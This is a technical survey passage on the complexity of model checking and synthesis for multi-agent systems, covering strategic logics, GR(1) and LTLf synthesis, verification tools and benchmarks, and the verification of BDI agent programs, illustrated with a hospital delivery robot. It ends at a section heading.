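If all agents see the full state, ATL is as easy to check as CTL on an explicit graph. The algorithm again works backwards from the goal, marking each state where the group has a joint action that leads to a marked state whatever the other agents do. According to *Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies* (2013), the same ATL formulas are true in this case whether agents have no memory or any finite amount.

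ATL* allows any LTL formula after ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, so a designer can ask whether the robot can guarantee delivery if the corridor is clear infinitely often. Agents may need memory to satisfy these formulas. For example, a robot in the corridor may have to visit both the dock and the ward (F dock ∧ F ward). A memoryless robot always leaves the corridor in the same direction, so it visits only one of them. The verifier translates the LTL formula into a deterministic automaton, combines it with the model and solves a parity game on the result. The automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, so verification can take doubly exponential time even with faster algorithms for parity games.

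ATL is harder to model-check than CTL when models are described compactly. In *On the Complexity of Practical ATL Model Checking*, van der Hoek, Lomuscio and Wooldridge (2006) measured the input as the length of a program in a simple modelling language, based on that of the ATL model checker Mocha. By this measure, ATL is EXPTIME-complete, while CTL is PSPACE-complete. This may explain why Mocha had been unexpectedly slow on small protocols. A verifier can search for a single path with little memory, but to find a strategy it must find a response to everything the other agents might do, in a model with exponentially many states.

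When agents observe only part of the state, the backward algorithm fails even on an explicit graph. It chooses an action for each state separately, so it would have the delivery robot leave at once in one of the two states it cannot tell apart and wait in the other. For agents without memory, *I Would If I Could* (2026) describes the standard alternative, which is to guess a complete uniform strategy, delete the transitions it never uses, and run the CTL algorithm on what is left. The number of strategies is finite, but a robot with 20 different sensor readings and four actions already has about a trillion.

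When a system is described compactly, a single strategy may be too large to write down. A robot that can see 40 yes-or-no facts needs a table with over a trillion rows. He and colleagues proved in October 2026 that checking ATL and ATL* is complete for P with a NEXP oracle for such descriptions, correcting an earlier claim by Huang, Chen and Su that both are NEXP-complete. The earlier hardness proof used formulas about only the next step. Under the objective definition, checking those formulas is PSPACE-complete, because only the action in the current state matters. Under the subjective definition, even one-step formulas are as hard to check as full ATL, because one agent may consider several states possible that look different to its partner, and the verifier must work out what the partner would do in each.

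Strategy Logic lets formulas name strategies, quantify over them and assign them to agents. It can express that two robots' strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither robot could do better by changing only its own strategy. A formula that expresses this has to hold one robot's strategy fixed while varying the other's, which ATL cannot do because it has no way to refer back to a strategy. According to *Satisfiability of ATL with strategy contexts* (2013), Strategy Logic's expressive power makes model checking nonelementary and satisfiability undecidable.

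Those results assume that agents remember their whole history. If agents have no memory, checking a Strategy Logic formula on an explicit graph is only PSPACE-complete, even when they see just part of the state. Each strategy is then a finite table, and the verifier can check the tables one at a time, reusing the same storage. For compact descriptions, He et al. place the problem in AEXP(poly), the class of problems solvable in exponential time with polynomially many switches between "for some" and "for every". For Strategy Logic, memory therefore raises the complexity far more than partial observation does.

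Model checking even plain ATL is undecidable when agents have partial observation and perfect recall. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman announced this result, citing a personal communication from Yannakakis, and other researchers repeated it for over a decade without a published proof. Dima and Ţiplea published a proof in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011).

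### How private observations can imitate a computer

The proof turns any Turing machine into a finite system with three agents. Agents 1 and 2 form a group against agent 3. The formula ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩ G ok means that the group can avoid an error state forever. It is true exactly when the machine never halts when started on an empty tape.

Early in a run, agent 3 picks one place on the tape, which is either a cell or the gap between two cells. From then on, the state records only what is at that place, such as the symbol in the cell and whether the machine's head is there. For a fixed strategy of agents 1 and 2, the runs for all of agent 3's possible choices together describe the whole tape at a given moment.

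Agents 1 and 2 cannot see the symbols. While agent 3 is choosing, one signal is visible only to agent 1 and another only to agent 2. The signals are timed so that agent 1 cannot tell a cell from the gap to its right, and agent 2 cannot tell a gap from the cell to its right:

cell 1 —(agent 1)— gap 1 —(agent 2)— cell 2 —(agent 1)— gap 2 —(agent 2)— cell 3 …

Suppose the head is on cell 1 and the machine's next step is to move right. In the run for cell 1, agent 1 must perform an action that represents this step, because any other action leads to the error state. Agent 1 has observed the same things in the run for gap 1, so it performs the same action there, which changes the state of the gap. At the next moment, agent 2 must perform the matching action in the run for gap 1. Agent 2 cannot distinguish that run from the run for cell 2, so it performs the same action there, and the head arrives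 at cell 2. When the head moves left, the agents swap roles. If the machine halts, every action leads the run for the head's cell to the error state.

As in the tiling proof, two agents take turns making the links, which here connect each place on the tape to the next. The agents exchange no messages in any run, but information still travels because each agent must act the same way in runs it cannot tell apart. Perfect recall is essential because an agent must remember when it saw its signal, however long ago that was.

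Dima and Ţiplea point out that the winning strategies are easy to compute. Each agent counts the moments that have passed and works out what the machine would be doing by then. The problem is undecidable because of how the agents' observations overlap. The same obstacle affects distributed synthesis, which involves constructing separate programs for agents that each see only part of the system.

### Conditions that restore decidability

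Verification is decidable for agents with private information and perfect recall if all their actions are public. Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues show in *Verification of Multi-agent Systems with Imperfect Information and Public Actions* that the problem is then 2EXPTIME-complete, the same complexity as verifying ATL* with full information. In battleships, one of their examples, the players hide their fleets but announce every shot, so all the uncertainty is about the starting position and each announcement can only reduce it. Open auctions and many card games have the same structure.

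*Verification of multi-agent systems with public actions against strategy logic* (2020), a later paper by the same group, extended decidability to a version of Strategy Logic that can express Nash equilibria. For the result to apply to the hospital, it would not be enough for the robots to broadcast every command they carry out. The person in the corridor is also an agent in the model and would have to announce every movement.

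*Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) proves that ATL* is also decidable when the agents' observations form a hierarchy, meaning that the agents can be put in order with each seeing at least as much as the one before it. A fleet controller that adds its own camera images to a robot's sensor readings comes after that robot in the order. Security clearances work in a similar way if people with a higher clearance can read everything below it. Agents 1 and 2 in the Turing machine proof do not meet the condition. Neither do two robots in different rooms, each with its own camera, but the hospital could fix this by sending images one way, from one robot to the other.

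A hierarchy makes the problem decidable but not necessarily feasible. Each further level can add another exponential to the complexity, much as each switch from one agent's knowledge to another's does for satisfiability.

Limiting memory is often more realistic, because every robot's memory is finite. If the designer fixes the number of memory states in advance, the problem is again solvable in polynomial time with an NP oracle for ATL, and in polynomial space for ATL*, according to *Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies*. The verifier can model one bit of memory as a switch that only its owner can see and set, then look for a memoryless strategy. One bit is enough for the delivery robot to remember that it has waited. However, a negative answer rules out only strategies with the chosen amount of memory. No algorithm can calculate how much memory would be enough in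 every case, because such an algorithm would make the general problem decidable.

Even a memoryless strategy can be a huge table that no person could learn. Natural strategies are short ordered lists of rules, in which the agent follows the first rule whose condition holds. The delivery robot could use this one:

1. If you are loaded in the dock and the corridor is clear, enter the corridor.
2. If you are loaded in the corridor, go on to the ward.
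3. Otherwise, wait.

The logic NatATL can express that a group has a natural strategy whose conditions have total size at most k. Aruta, Malvone and colleagues (2026) summarise its complexity in *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics*. For memoryless strategies, model checking is in P if k is fixed, and complete for P with an NP oracle if k is part of the input. *When Natural Strategies Meet Fuzziness and Resource-Bounded Actions* (2025) adds degrees of truth and action costs to the logic without raising that complexity.

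The polynomial result for fixed k has limited practical use because k appears in the exponent. With five basic facts, three connectives, four actions and k = 4, the upper bound on the number of candidate strategies is about 7 × 10¹⁶. Natural strategies suit problems in which people have to follow the rules, and researchers have used them to study auctions and voting protocols. Aruta and colleagues' definition lets a condition mention any fact about the state, so for a robot behind a solid door, the designer would have to restrict conditions to facts that the robot can observe.

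If a system meets none of these conditions, a verifier can still look for partial answers. *Towards the Verification of Strategic Properties in Multi-Agent Systems with Imperfect Information* (2021) describes a method that finds parts of the model without hidden information, solves the strategic questions there, and uses the results to check the whole formula. Its answers are correct, but like any such method, it must sometimes fail to give one. A verifier can also run a simple test of whether a group could guarantee its goal if it saw everything. If not, the group cannot guarantee the goal when it sees less.

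### What the tools can check

MCMAS is an open-source model checker for multi-agent systems that stores sets of states as binary decision diagrams. In 2016 it was the only public tool for ATL with partial observation, although *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2016) notes that this was not its main purpose. The paper also reports that there were few benchmarks, and that most experiments used a single strategic operator and either one agent or several with identical observations. These experiments avoided the combination of different observations that causes undecidability, but they were still difficult for exact methods.

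Later versions of MCMAS handle parts of Strategy Logic. *Scalable Verification of Strategy Logic through Three-valued Abstraction* (Belardinelli, Ferrando and colleagues, 2023) extends the tool to check simplified models in which a formula can be true, false or undefined.

ATL\*AS is a newer checker for ATL\* with full information. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli (2025), in *ATL\*AS*, compared it with the version of MCMAS for one-goal Strategy Logic, a fragment that contains ATL\* and is also 2EXPTIME-complete to check. In their benchmark, several processes compete for a shared resource, and the checker must determine whether each process can ensure it never waits forever.

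| Processes | States | ATL\*AS | MCMAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0.9 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| 4 | 49 | 3 seconds | 4 minutes |
| 6 | 257 | 21 seconds | 17 hours |

The improvement is large, but 257 states is a very small model. Three delivery robots sharing the corridor have 432. ATL\*AS can handle much larger models if every run ends after a fixed number of steps, because the automata are then simpler. On a model of agents operating a counter, it checked over three million states in under an hour and a half. A version that listed the states one by one took more than 27 hours for about half a million. Formula length was a separate limit. With 19 or more nested goals, every program tested for translating formulas into automata ran out of resources on a model with only about 1,000 states.

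Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli also modelled an attacker and two defenders on a network of five servers. Models with over a million states took less than an hour to analyse. The smallest budget with which the defenders could guarantee that a server would not stay compromised ranged from 10 to 14, depending on how the defenders assess suspicious events.

Real defenders see only part of what the attacker does, and modelling this with perfect recall would make the problem undecidable. The model therefore gives defenders full information and uses their level of suspicion to restrict which actions they may take. Their choice among the permitted actions can still depend on facts that real defenders could not see. So if the tool finds that a budget of 9 is too small, it is also too small for less informed defenders under the same restrictions, but if the tool finds that 10 is enough,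 real defenders may still need more.

The STV tools are designed for partial observation. *STV+Reductions* (2023) describes a version that uses approximations to bound the answer from above and below, and partial-order reduction to shrink the model. It can also check whether two models are equivalent from a given group's point of view, so a designer can safely verify the smaller one. *STV+AGR* (2022) instead splits the system into components and verifies each under assumptions about the others.

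For natural strategies, the feasible model sizes are smaller still. Aruta and colleagues report that an existing tool, NatSTV, took about 0.8 seconds for a model with six states and over five minutes for one with 12, and timed out at 14. Most of the work is searching through candidate strategies, since checking each one is easy. They therefore had a language model, Qwen3-32B, propose strategies and used VITAMIN, a modular model checker for multi-agent systems, to check them. This took about 200 seconds for a model with 50 states and a group of 11 agents.

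A mistake by the language model cannot lead to a false guarantee, because the system accepts a strategy only after VITAMIN has verified it. The combination gave the right result in 92 percent of 1,411 test cases. In 41 of the others, the language model proposed a strategy that VITAMIN rejected. In the remaining 72, it found no valid strategy, although an ordinary ATL check had not ruled one out. The running times are not directly comparable with NatSTV's, because an exhaustive search that finishes can also prove that no strategy within the bound exists.

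## Can a correct agent be generated from its specification?

A model checker needs an agent that somebody has already written. Pnueli (2006), in *Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications*, asked why anyone should verify programs if a computer can construct correct ones. In the early 1960s, the logician Church had posed the problem of finding an algorithm that takes a formula about a circuit's inputs and outputs and either finds a circuit whose every behaviour satisfies the formula or reports that there is none. Rabin, and separately Büchi and Landweber, solved it in 1969, according to *Reactive Synthesis* (2018). But Church's formulas can quantify over sets of moments, so synthesis from them takes nonelementary time.

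Two early attempts to synthesise programs from temporal logic treated the problem as satisfiability. *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, 2011) points out that this approach ignores an environment that works against the program. In 1989, Pnueli and Rosner treated synthesis as a game between the program and its environment, and proved that it is 2EXPTIME-complete for linear temporal logic (LTL).

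### Where the two exponentials come from

The first exponential is the same as in model checking. A formula of length n becomes an automaton with about 2ⁿ states, which can guess what will happen later in the run. Guessing does no harm in model checking, because the search is for a complete run and the guesses can be chosen to fit it, but a program has to act before it receives the environment's later inputs.

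The formula F G ¬person ∨ G F person states that the corridor is either clear from some moment on or occupied infinitely often. Every run satisfies it, so every program does too. An automaton for it may begin by guessing which half will come true. If the program had to commit to that guess, the person could make it wrong by coming back again and again or by staying away. The synthesis algorithm therefore needs a deterministic automaton, which tracks all guesses at once. Making the automaton deterministic adds the second exponential. The algorithm then solves a parity game on the automaton, and a winning strategy is the program.

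Some specifications need programs with a doubly exponential number of states. Suppose the robot scans any number of parcels, each with an n-bit barcode. A nurse then types in a code, and the robot must answer "yes" if and only if it has scanned that code. A formula whose length grows like n² can express this by comparing each bit of the nurse's code with the corresponding bit of a scanned code. The program needs a different state for each possible set of scanned codes, because the robot must remember which of the 2ⁿ codes it has scanned. With n = 10, there are 1,024 codes and about 10³⁰⁸ possible sets.

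The same program is small when written as ordinary code, since it needs only 1,024 bits of memory. *Synthesis of Succinct Systems* (2012) discusses a common defence of synthesis, that LTL describes systems very compactly and that the running time reflects the size of the result. Size here means the number of states and transitions, which can be exponentially larger than the size of a circuit or program that does the same job.

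### Two robots with separate inputs

Pnueli and Rosner also proved, in 1990, that synthesis is undecidable for two components that see different inputs. A version of the argument puts two robots in separate rooms, each with a button and a printer. At each press of its button, a robot must print the tape of a given Turing machine, beginning with the starting tape and advancing by one step per press. LTL cannot count presses without limit, but it can compare two tapes cell by cell as the robots print them side by side. The specification makes two comparisons:

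- If people always press both buttons together, the two tapes must be identical.
- If the second robot's first press coincides with the first robot's second press, and all later presses coincide, the first robot's tape must always be exactly one step ahead.

A single program that saw both buttons could pass the comparisons without simulating the machine, by printing the first one or two tapes over and over. Separate robots can pass both comparisons only by printing the machine's true computation, because neither can detect which comparison applies. If the formula also forbids any tape on which the machine has halted, suitable programs exist exactly when the machine never halts, so the problem is undecidable. It becomes decidable when one robot sees everything the other sees, as it does for ATL\* when observations form a hierarchy.

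### The hospital's task in GR(1)

The best-known tractable fragment of LTL is generalised reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1). Its formulas have this form:

(θₑ ∧ G ρₑ ∧ GF a₁ ∧ … ∧ GF aₘ) → (θₛ ∧ G ρₛ ∧ GF g₁ ∧ … ∧ GF gₙ)

The left side contains assumptions about the environment, and the right side contains guarantees by the system, here the robot. On each side, θ describes the start, ρ restricts single steps, and the remaining parts must hold infinitely often. The hospital's task fits this form:

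| | Assumption about the person | Guarantee by the robot |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | ¬person | dock ∧ ¬loaded |
| At every step | None | The floor plan, the loading rules and the corridor rule |
| Infinitely often | ¬person | loaded; ¬loaded |

The delivery rule does not have the form GF g. But this robot can unload only in the ward, so it delivers every parcel it picks up if and only if it is empty infinitely often. The other goal, GF loaded, rules out a robot that stays idle in the dock.

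The algorithm calculates the set of states from which the robot can win. Write ⊚S for the states from which the robot can make sure that the next state is in S, whatever the person does. For goal number j, the winning set is:

Zⱼ = μY.νX.((gⱼ ∧ ⊚Zⱼ₊₁) ∨ ⊚Y ∨ (person ∧ ⊚X))

After the last goal, the numbering returns to the first. The algorithm starts with each Zⱼ equal to the set of all 12 states and removes states until nothing changes.

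For the goal ¬loaded, the six empty states qualify immediately. Working backwards from them, ⊚Y adds the loaded ward states, where the robot can unload, then the loaded corridor states, and then "dock, loaded, clear". In "dock, loaded, person" the robot can only wait, which person ∧ ⊚X covers. If the person stays forever, the assumption is false, so the robot has met the specification. If the person leaves, the robot is in a state the algorithm has already marked. All 12 states are therefore winning. The calculation for the goal *loaded* is similar, with "ward, empty, person" as the difficult state. The robot's program pursues one goal until it reaches it and then switches to the other, as the cautious program does.

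Without the assumption that the corridor is clear infinitely often, the formula loses its third part and the winning sets become empty, so no program can satisfy the specification. The method also requires the robot to observe every input, so it must be able to see through the hospital's doors.

Bloem and colleagues prove that the algorithm needs at most about n × m × |Σ|² steps, where Σ is the set of all assignments to the variables. This is quadratic in the number of states, but each additional yes-or-no variable doubles that number and quadruples the bound. Ten robots and a person need 31 variables, which gives a bound of roughly 10¹⁹ steps. Each step handles a whole set of states, and real problems often need far fewer steps than the bound. The time is still singly exponential in the length of the specification, as *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) notes, so GR(1)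 removes only one of the two exponentials of LTL synthesis.

It does so by leaving part of the work to the designer, who has to supply deterministic automata instead of arbitrary formulas. For the barcode task, the designer would have to add all 1,024 bits of memory as variables. Bloem and colleagues argue that realistic specifications are rarely so hard to express this way. They synthesised a buffer specified by IBM and an arbiter for a widely used on-chip bus. Earlier work had handled only toy examples such as lifts and traffic lights.

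### How many common requirements fit

In *GR(1) Synthesis for LTL Specification Patterns*, Maoz and Ringert translated into GR(1) 52 of the 55 patterns that Dwyer and colleagues had compiled as common in industrial specifications. Each use of a pattern needs at most three extra variables. "Whenever p, eventually q", the pattern behind the delivery rule, needs only one, a flag that is set at p, cleared at q, and required to be clear infinitely often. Of the three patterns that do not fit GR(1), one appeared once in the 555 requirements that Dwyer and colleagues examined, and the other two never appeared.

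The extra variables still enlarge the state space. *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016) reports that these variables made up more than half the variables in a specification for a small robot, although synthesis took only a few seconds. Dwyer and colleagues drew their patterns from specifications for model checking, and synthesis may need different ones.

Maoz and Ringert checked their translations with a model checker and found that three were wrong, because a tool they relied on had produced incorrect automata. The guarantee that a program is "correct by construction" therefore depends on the correctness of the software that constructs it.

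An engineer can also write the wrong specification. *Reactive Synthesis* gives the difficulty of writing complete specifications as the main reason synthesis is less widespread than model checking. A human programmer fills gaps in a specification with common sense, but a synthesis algorithm may return any program that satisfies the formula.

### When an assumption about the environment fails

The forklift example shows how easily assumptions go wrong. Its engineers assumed that driving forward eventually leads to a station unless the forklift stops. This was not enough, because obstacles could keep appearing and another rule made the forklift stop for them. The engineers therefore added an assumption that obstacles block the forklift at most twice between stations. The synthesised program is guaranteed to meet its specification only where this assumption holds.

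*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a flight control system that has to work correctly as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. When too many arrive, the formula "assumption implies guarantee" is true whatever the system does. The synthesised program may then stop serving planes altogether, whereas a human designer would have let the extra planes wait.

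GR(1) algorithms use a stricter reading, under which the robot must obey its step-by-step rules for as long as the environment obeys its own. The robot must therefore keep following the corridor rule even if somebody stays in the corridor forever, because the assumption GF ¬person doesn't restrict any single step. But if the designer had also assumed that the corridor never holds more than one person, the arrival of a second would release the robot from the corridor rule too.

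A synthesised agent can make the assumption about its environment false. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, placed a robot and a moving obstacle in a maze with six cells. The robot had to keep visiting two corners, on the assumption that the obstacle kept visiting the other two. Slugs, a standard synthesis tool, produced a robot that moves into one of the obstacle's corners when it can and stays there forever. The obstacle can then no longer do what the specification assumes, so the robot meets the specification without having to visit its own corners. Majumdar and colleagues' algorithm requires the agent to always leave the environment able to satisfy its recurring assumptions. The algorithm needs a fourth nested fixed point, but its complexity bound remains quadratic in the number of states.

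Designers can guard against this trick by checking whether the environment could satisfy the assumption whatever the robot does, which is a synthesis problem with the roles of robot and environment exchanged. Assumptions that are simply false need other remedies. Some methods produce programs that tolerate up to k violations between periods of normal behaviour. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) describes robots that detect a violation during a task, relax the assumption to allow what they observed, and acquire new skills to finish the task. Detection works for assumptions about single steps, but no observation can refute GF ¬person, because the person might still leave later.

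### Tasks that end

LTLf has the same operators as LTL but describes finite runs, so it suits the many tasks that end, such as "deliver these five parcels and return to the dock". De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-trace and generalized-reactivity specifications in temporal synthesis*, name LTLf and GR(1) as the two success stories of LTL synthesis.

De Giacomo and Vardi proved in 2015 that LTLf synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete, so its worst case is no better than LTL's. The barcode task shows why, since it ends after finitely many steps but still needs a doubly exponential number of states. The algorithms are simpler, however. Automata for infinite runs are hard to make deterministic, whereas the standard textbook method works for finite runs. The game is also simpler, because the program only has to reach an accepting state. Duret-Lutz and Zhu (2026), in *Engineering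 an LTLf Synthesis Tool*, solve the game while building it, and their tool outperforms existing ones on their own benchmarks. Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2025), in *LTLf+ and PPLTL+*, extend the approach to infinite runs. Their logics can express everything LTL can but still need only automata for finite runs.

Tools for full LTL compete each year in SYNTCOMP, the reactive synthesis competition. Strix dominated its LTL realizability tracks, where tools decide only whether a suitable program exists, until Křetínský, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2025) reported that their tool, SemML, had won them. Both tools build automata and solve games, but SemML also uses machine learning. Schmitt and colleagues (2026) instead have language models propose circuits for problems of the same kind and check them with verification tools. Checking a proposed circuit against an LTL formula is only PSPACE-complete,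 so this approach avoids the doubly exponential construction if the model finds a correct circuit, but it cannot by itself show that none exists.

### Does any suitable agent exist?

Wooldridge and Dunne studied a more basic form of synthesis, the agent design problem. The task is to design an agent that either reaches a goal state in every run (achievement) or reaches a bad state in no run (maintenance). The environment has finitely many states and actions, and a short program determines which states may follow each action, possibly taking the whole history into account. For example, a hospital lift might break down after its fifth use, so the robot's current location does not determine what the lift will do.

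Without a limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, because the environment could open the ward only when an arbitrary computation halts. If an agent for an achievement task exists, a search will eventually find it. For maintenance tasks, even an unlimited search cannot always confirm that an agent exists when one does. The table shows what changes when the number of steps is limited or the agent has no memory. NL is a class of problems within P that need very little memory to solve.

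| Environment | Agent remembers everything | Agent sees only the current state |
|---|---|---|
| History matters, no limit on steps | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| History matters, limited steps, uncertain outcomes | PSPACE-complete | Complete for NP with an NP oracle |
| History matters, limited steps, certain outcomes | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Only the current state matters, limited steps, uncertain outcomes | P-complete | P-complete |
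| Only the current state matters, limited steps, certain outcomes | NL-complete | NL-complete |

*On the Computational Complexity of Designing Bounded Agents* (Laurence, Dunne and Wooldridge, 2003) gives the results for agents without memory in environments where history matters. For example, a robot might pass a row of light switches, setting each one on or off once, and then reach a door that opens only if the settings make a given propositional formula true. Finding an agent that gets through the door means finding settings that satisfy the formula, which is an NP-complete problem.

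If a visitor sets a second switch after each of the robot's, a robot that remembers the visitor's choices can adapt to them. The designer then has to find a good reply to every sequence of choices, which is PSPACE-complete. A robot without memory has to use the same settings whatever the visitor does. Determining whether such settings exist is easier, but a memoryless robot may fail where one with memory would succeed. Laurence and colleagues show that, for any fixed k, remembering the last k states and actions gives the same complexity as remembering only the current state.

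When history matters, the problem remains hard even with few states. Stewart proves in *The complexity of achievement and maintenance problems in agent-based systems* that it is still PSPACE-complete with only three states and two actions, because the difficulty lies in the program that reads the history. For exponentially longer runs, which suit maintenance tasks better, Stewart finds that the complexity classes rise by an exponential, for example from PSPACE to EXPSPACE.

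### The same question in planning

Classical planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a known start to a goal, when every action has one certain outcome. If every state is listed, this is a search for a path. But the usual language, STRIPS, describes each action by the facts it requires, adds and deletes. Stewart notes that planning in STRIPS is PSPACE-complete. A few dozen facts can describe a binary counter, so even the shortest plan may have over a trillion steps.

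Uncertainty makes planning even harder. Littman showed in 1997 that if actions have several possible outcomes but the robot sees the full state, finding a plan that is certain to succeed is EXPTIME-complete. A robot that sees nothing must track the set of states it might be in, and k facts give 2 to the power of 2ᵏ such sets. Haslum and Jonsson proved that planning without observations is EXPSPACE-complete. With partial observations, the plan must also branch on what the robot sees, and Rintanen proved in 2004 that this makes the problem 2EXPTIME-complete.

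Researchers who add probabilities usually list every state and ask whether the robot can reach a given average reward. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that partially observed planning is PSPACE-complete if the number of steps is no larger than the number of states. Madani, Hanks and Condon later proved that it is undecidable if the number of steps has no limit.

Decentralised planning, in which each robot acts on its own observations, is harder still. Bernstein and colleagues proved that planning for just two such robots over a limited number of steps is NEXP-complete, and NEXP provably contains problems outside NP. A single robot can use its observations to work out how likely each state is, and then choose its next action. With two robots, the best action for one depends on what the other would do after observations the first has not seen, so the designer has to choose both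 complete plans together. If each robot makes one of two observations after every action, a ten-step plan has to specify an action for each of 1,023 possible histories. With four actions to choose from, each robot has about 10⁶¹⁶ possible plans.

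## What has been proved about agent programs that were actually written?

Researchers have verified some hand-written agent programs, all of them small. Much of this work uses belief-desire-intention (BDI) languages, which represent beliefs, goals and plans explicitly, so a verifier can inspect them.

Many of these languages descend from AgentSpeak, which Rao introduced in 1996. An AgentSpeak program consists of initial beliefs and a library of plans. Each plan has a triggering event, a condition on the agent's beliefs, and a list of steps. The delivery robot might have this one:

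`+!deliver(P) : loaded(P) & at(dock) & clear <- enter_corridor; !deliver(P).`

The plan applies when the robot acquires the goal of delivering parcel P and believes that P is loaded, that the robot itself is in the dock, and that the corridor is clear. The robot then enters the corridor and takes up the goal again from there. In each cycle, the interpreter that runs the program updates the robot's beliefs from sensors and messages, picks an event, finds a plan whose condition holds, and carries out one step of one plan in progress.

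### Making AgentSpeak finite

AgentSpeak does not limit how many beliefs an agent holds or how many plans it has in progress, so a program can have infinitely many states. In *Verifying Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking*, Bordini, Fisher and colleagues defined a finite version, AgentSpeak(F), in which the user sets nine limits. Three apply to the program text and cap the arguments in a fact, the conditions in a plan, and the variables in a plan. The other six cap what the agent can store as it runs: beliefs of any one kind, beliefs in total, waiting events, plans in progress, actions waiting for execution, and unread messages. If an agent exceeds a limit during verification, the model checker stops with an error, so a limit that is too low cannot produce a false proof.

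Programmers also lose some features of the language. A fact may contain constants and variables but no compound terms, so `deliver(p7)` is allowed and `deliver(parcel(p7, ward))` is not. A plan cannot get a value back in the usual way, by calling a goal with an unfilled variable, so the programmer has to store the value as a belief and look it up afterwards. Negated conditions cannot contain unfilled variables either, although Rao's original language had the same restriction.

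One translator turns an AgentSpeak(F) program into the input language of SPIN, a model checker that NASA researchers had already used on the Remote Agent spacecraft controller. Another turns it into Java for Java PathFinder (JPF), which explores all the executions of a compiled Java program. With the Java version, the user has to set few limits in advance but still has to keep the data from growing too much.

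Bordini and colleagues stated requirements in a language that defines belief and intention by what the program stores. An agent believes a fact if the fact is in its belief store, and intends a goal if the goal belongs to a plan in progress. A requirement about beliefs then becomes an ordinary LTL formula about the program's data, which existing model checkers can handle. The definition of belief also avoids logical omniscience, since the agent believes only what it has stored. The language cannot express what the robot believes about the lift controller's beliefs, and it leaves out the operator X.

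The method was tested on two robots that clear garbage from a grid of 25 squares. The first robot finds garbage and carries it to the second, which burns it. The first robot's arm may fail to pick up a piece, but never more than twice in a row. Five of the six requirements held. The model checkers found a run that violates the other one, which had seemed obviously true: whenever the first robot believes there is garbage where it stands, there will eventually be garbage at the incinerator. The second robot can burn the last piece while the first is still standing at the incinerator and has not yet updated its beliefs.

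### Exploring the program and its interpreter together

A translator for AgentSpeak does not work for other BDI languages. In 2006 the universities of Durham and Liverpool began the MCAPL project (Model Checking Agent Programming Languages) to build one verifier for many of them. *Model checking agent programming languages* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) describes the result, a Java library for writing interpreters and a model checker called Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), which extends JPF. With the library, an interpreter for one existing language took about a week to write, and another took about two. The team's own BDI language, Gwendolen, was designed for verification and has plans much like those of AgentSpeak.

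AJPF runs the agent program in the interpreter, so the code it checks can be the same code that later controls the robot. Where the run could continue in more than one way, for example because a sensor might give either of two readings, AJPF saves the state, follows one possibility and later returns to try the others.

Requirements combine LTL with operators for what an agent believes, has as a goal or intends, for the last action it took, and for what is true in its simulated surroundings. As in AgentSpeak(F), these operators apply only to single facts, so a designer cannot nest beliefs. Requirements also cannot refer to clock time.

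AJPF is slow because each step of the agent is a full reasoning cycle. A cycle takes many Java instructions, and JPF executes each of them on a slow, special virtual machine. The table compares three checks of the requirement that the first garbage robot at some point intends to resume its search and believes that it is searching.

| Method | States | Time | Time per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpeak(F) in SPIN | 333,413 | 66 seconds | 0.0002 seconds |
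| AgentSpeak(F) in JPF | 236,946 | 18 hours 49 minutes | 0.3 seconds |
| Gwendolen in AJPF | 23,655 | 9 hours | 1.4 seconds |

The last two rows are only roughly comparable, because JPF changed between the experiments. AJPF has a tenth as many states partly because it treats stretches of interpreter code as single steps, ignores counters that don't affect behaviour, and checks the requirement only at the end of each reasoning cycle. Despite these savings, the number of states grew exponentially when Dennis and colleagues added agents to simulated auctions and to a scheme for allocating tasks, and they stopped at six agents.

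### Right choices instead of good outcomes

An agent program is only one part of a robot, and AJPF cannot explore every possible state of a physical environment such as a hospital. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) therefore proves that the agent never chooses something it believes to be bad, rather than that nothing bad ever happens.

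For the delivery robot, let Bel mean "the agent believes that" and Does mean "the agent has just given the command to". The original rule and its replacement are:

Corridor rule: G((person ∧ ¬corridor) → X ¬corridor)

Choice rule: G(Does enter → Bel clear)

Under the choice rule, the agent gives the command to enter only when it believes the corridor is clear, and AJPF can check this on the agent program alone. The corridor rule is about where the robot and the person actually are, so the designer needs two assumptions to derive it from the choice rule. The sensors must be accurate enough that nobody is in the corridor whenever the agent believes it is clear, and the control system must move the robot into the corridor only on the agent's command. Under these assumptions, the robot enters only when the agent believes the corridor is clear, and therefore only when nobody is in it.

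A robot whose camera has frozen on an old image of an empty corridor breaks the corridor rule but obeys the choice rule. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying autonomous systems*, regard this distinction as a strength because it separates an agent that causes harm because its information was wrong from one that knew of the danger and went ahead. They argue that nobody can model the real world precisely enough to guarantee outcomes, and that we judge people in a similar way, considering their behaviour safe if they competently made the safest choice they could, given what they knew.

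People also expect a driver to look, but a carelessly written formula can leave this out. Dennis and colleagues write their general requirement as "always, the agent believes that nothing bad is the case", but explain it as "the agent never believes that something bad happens". A robot with no sensors satisfies the second version, since it never believes that anybody is in the corridor. In AgentSpeak(F) the two versions are equivalent, because an agent counts as believing that a fact is false whenever the fact is missing from its store. The choice rule avoids the problem if only a sensor reading can add the belief *clear*.

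### Search and rescue, satellites and cruise control

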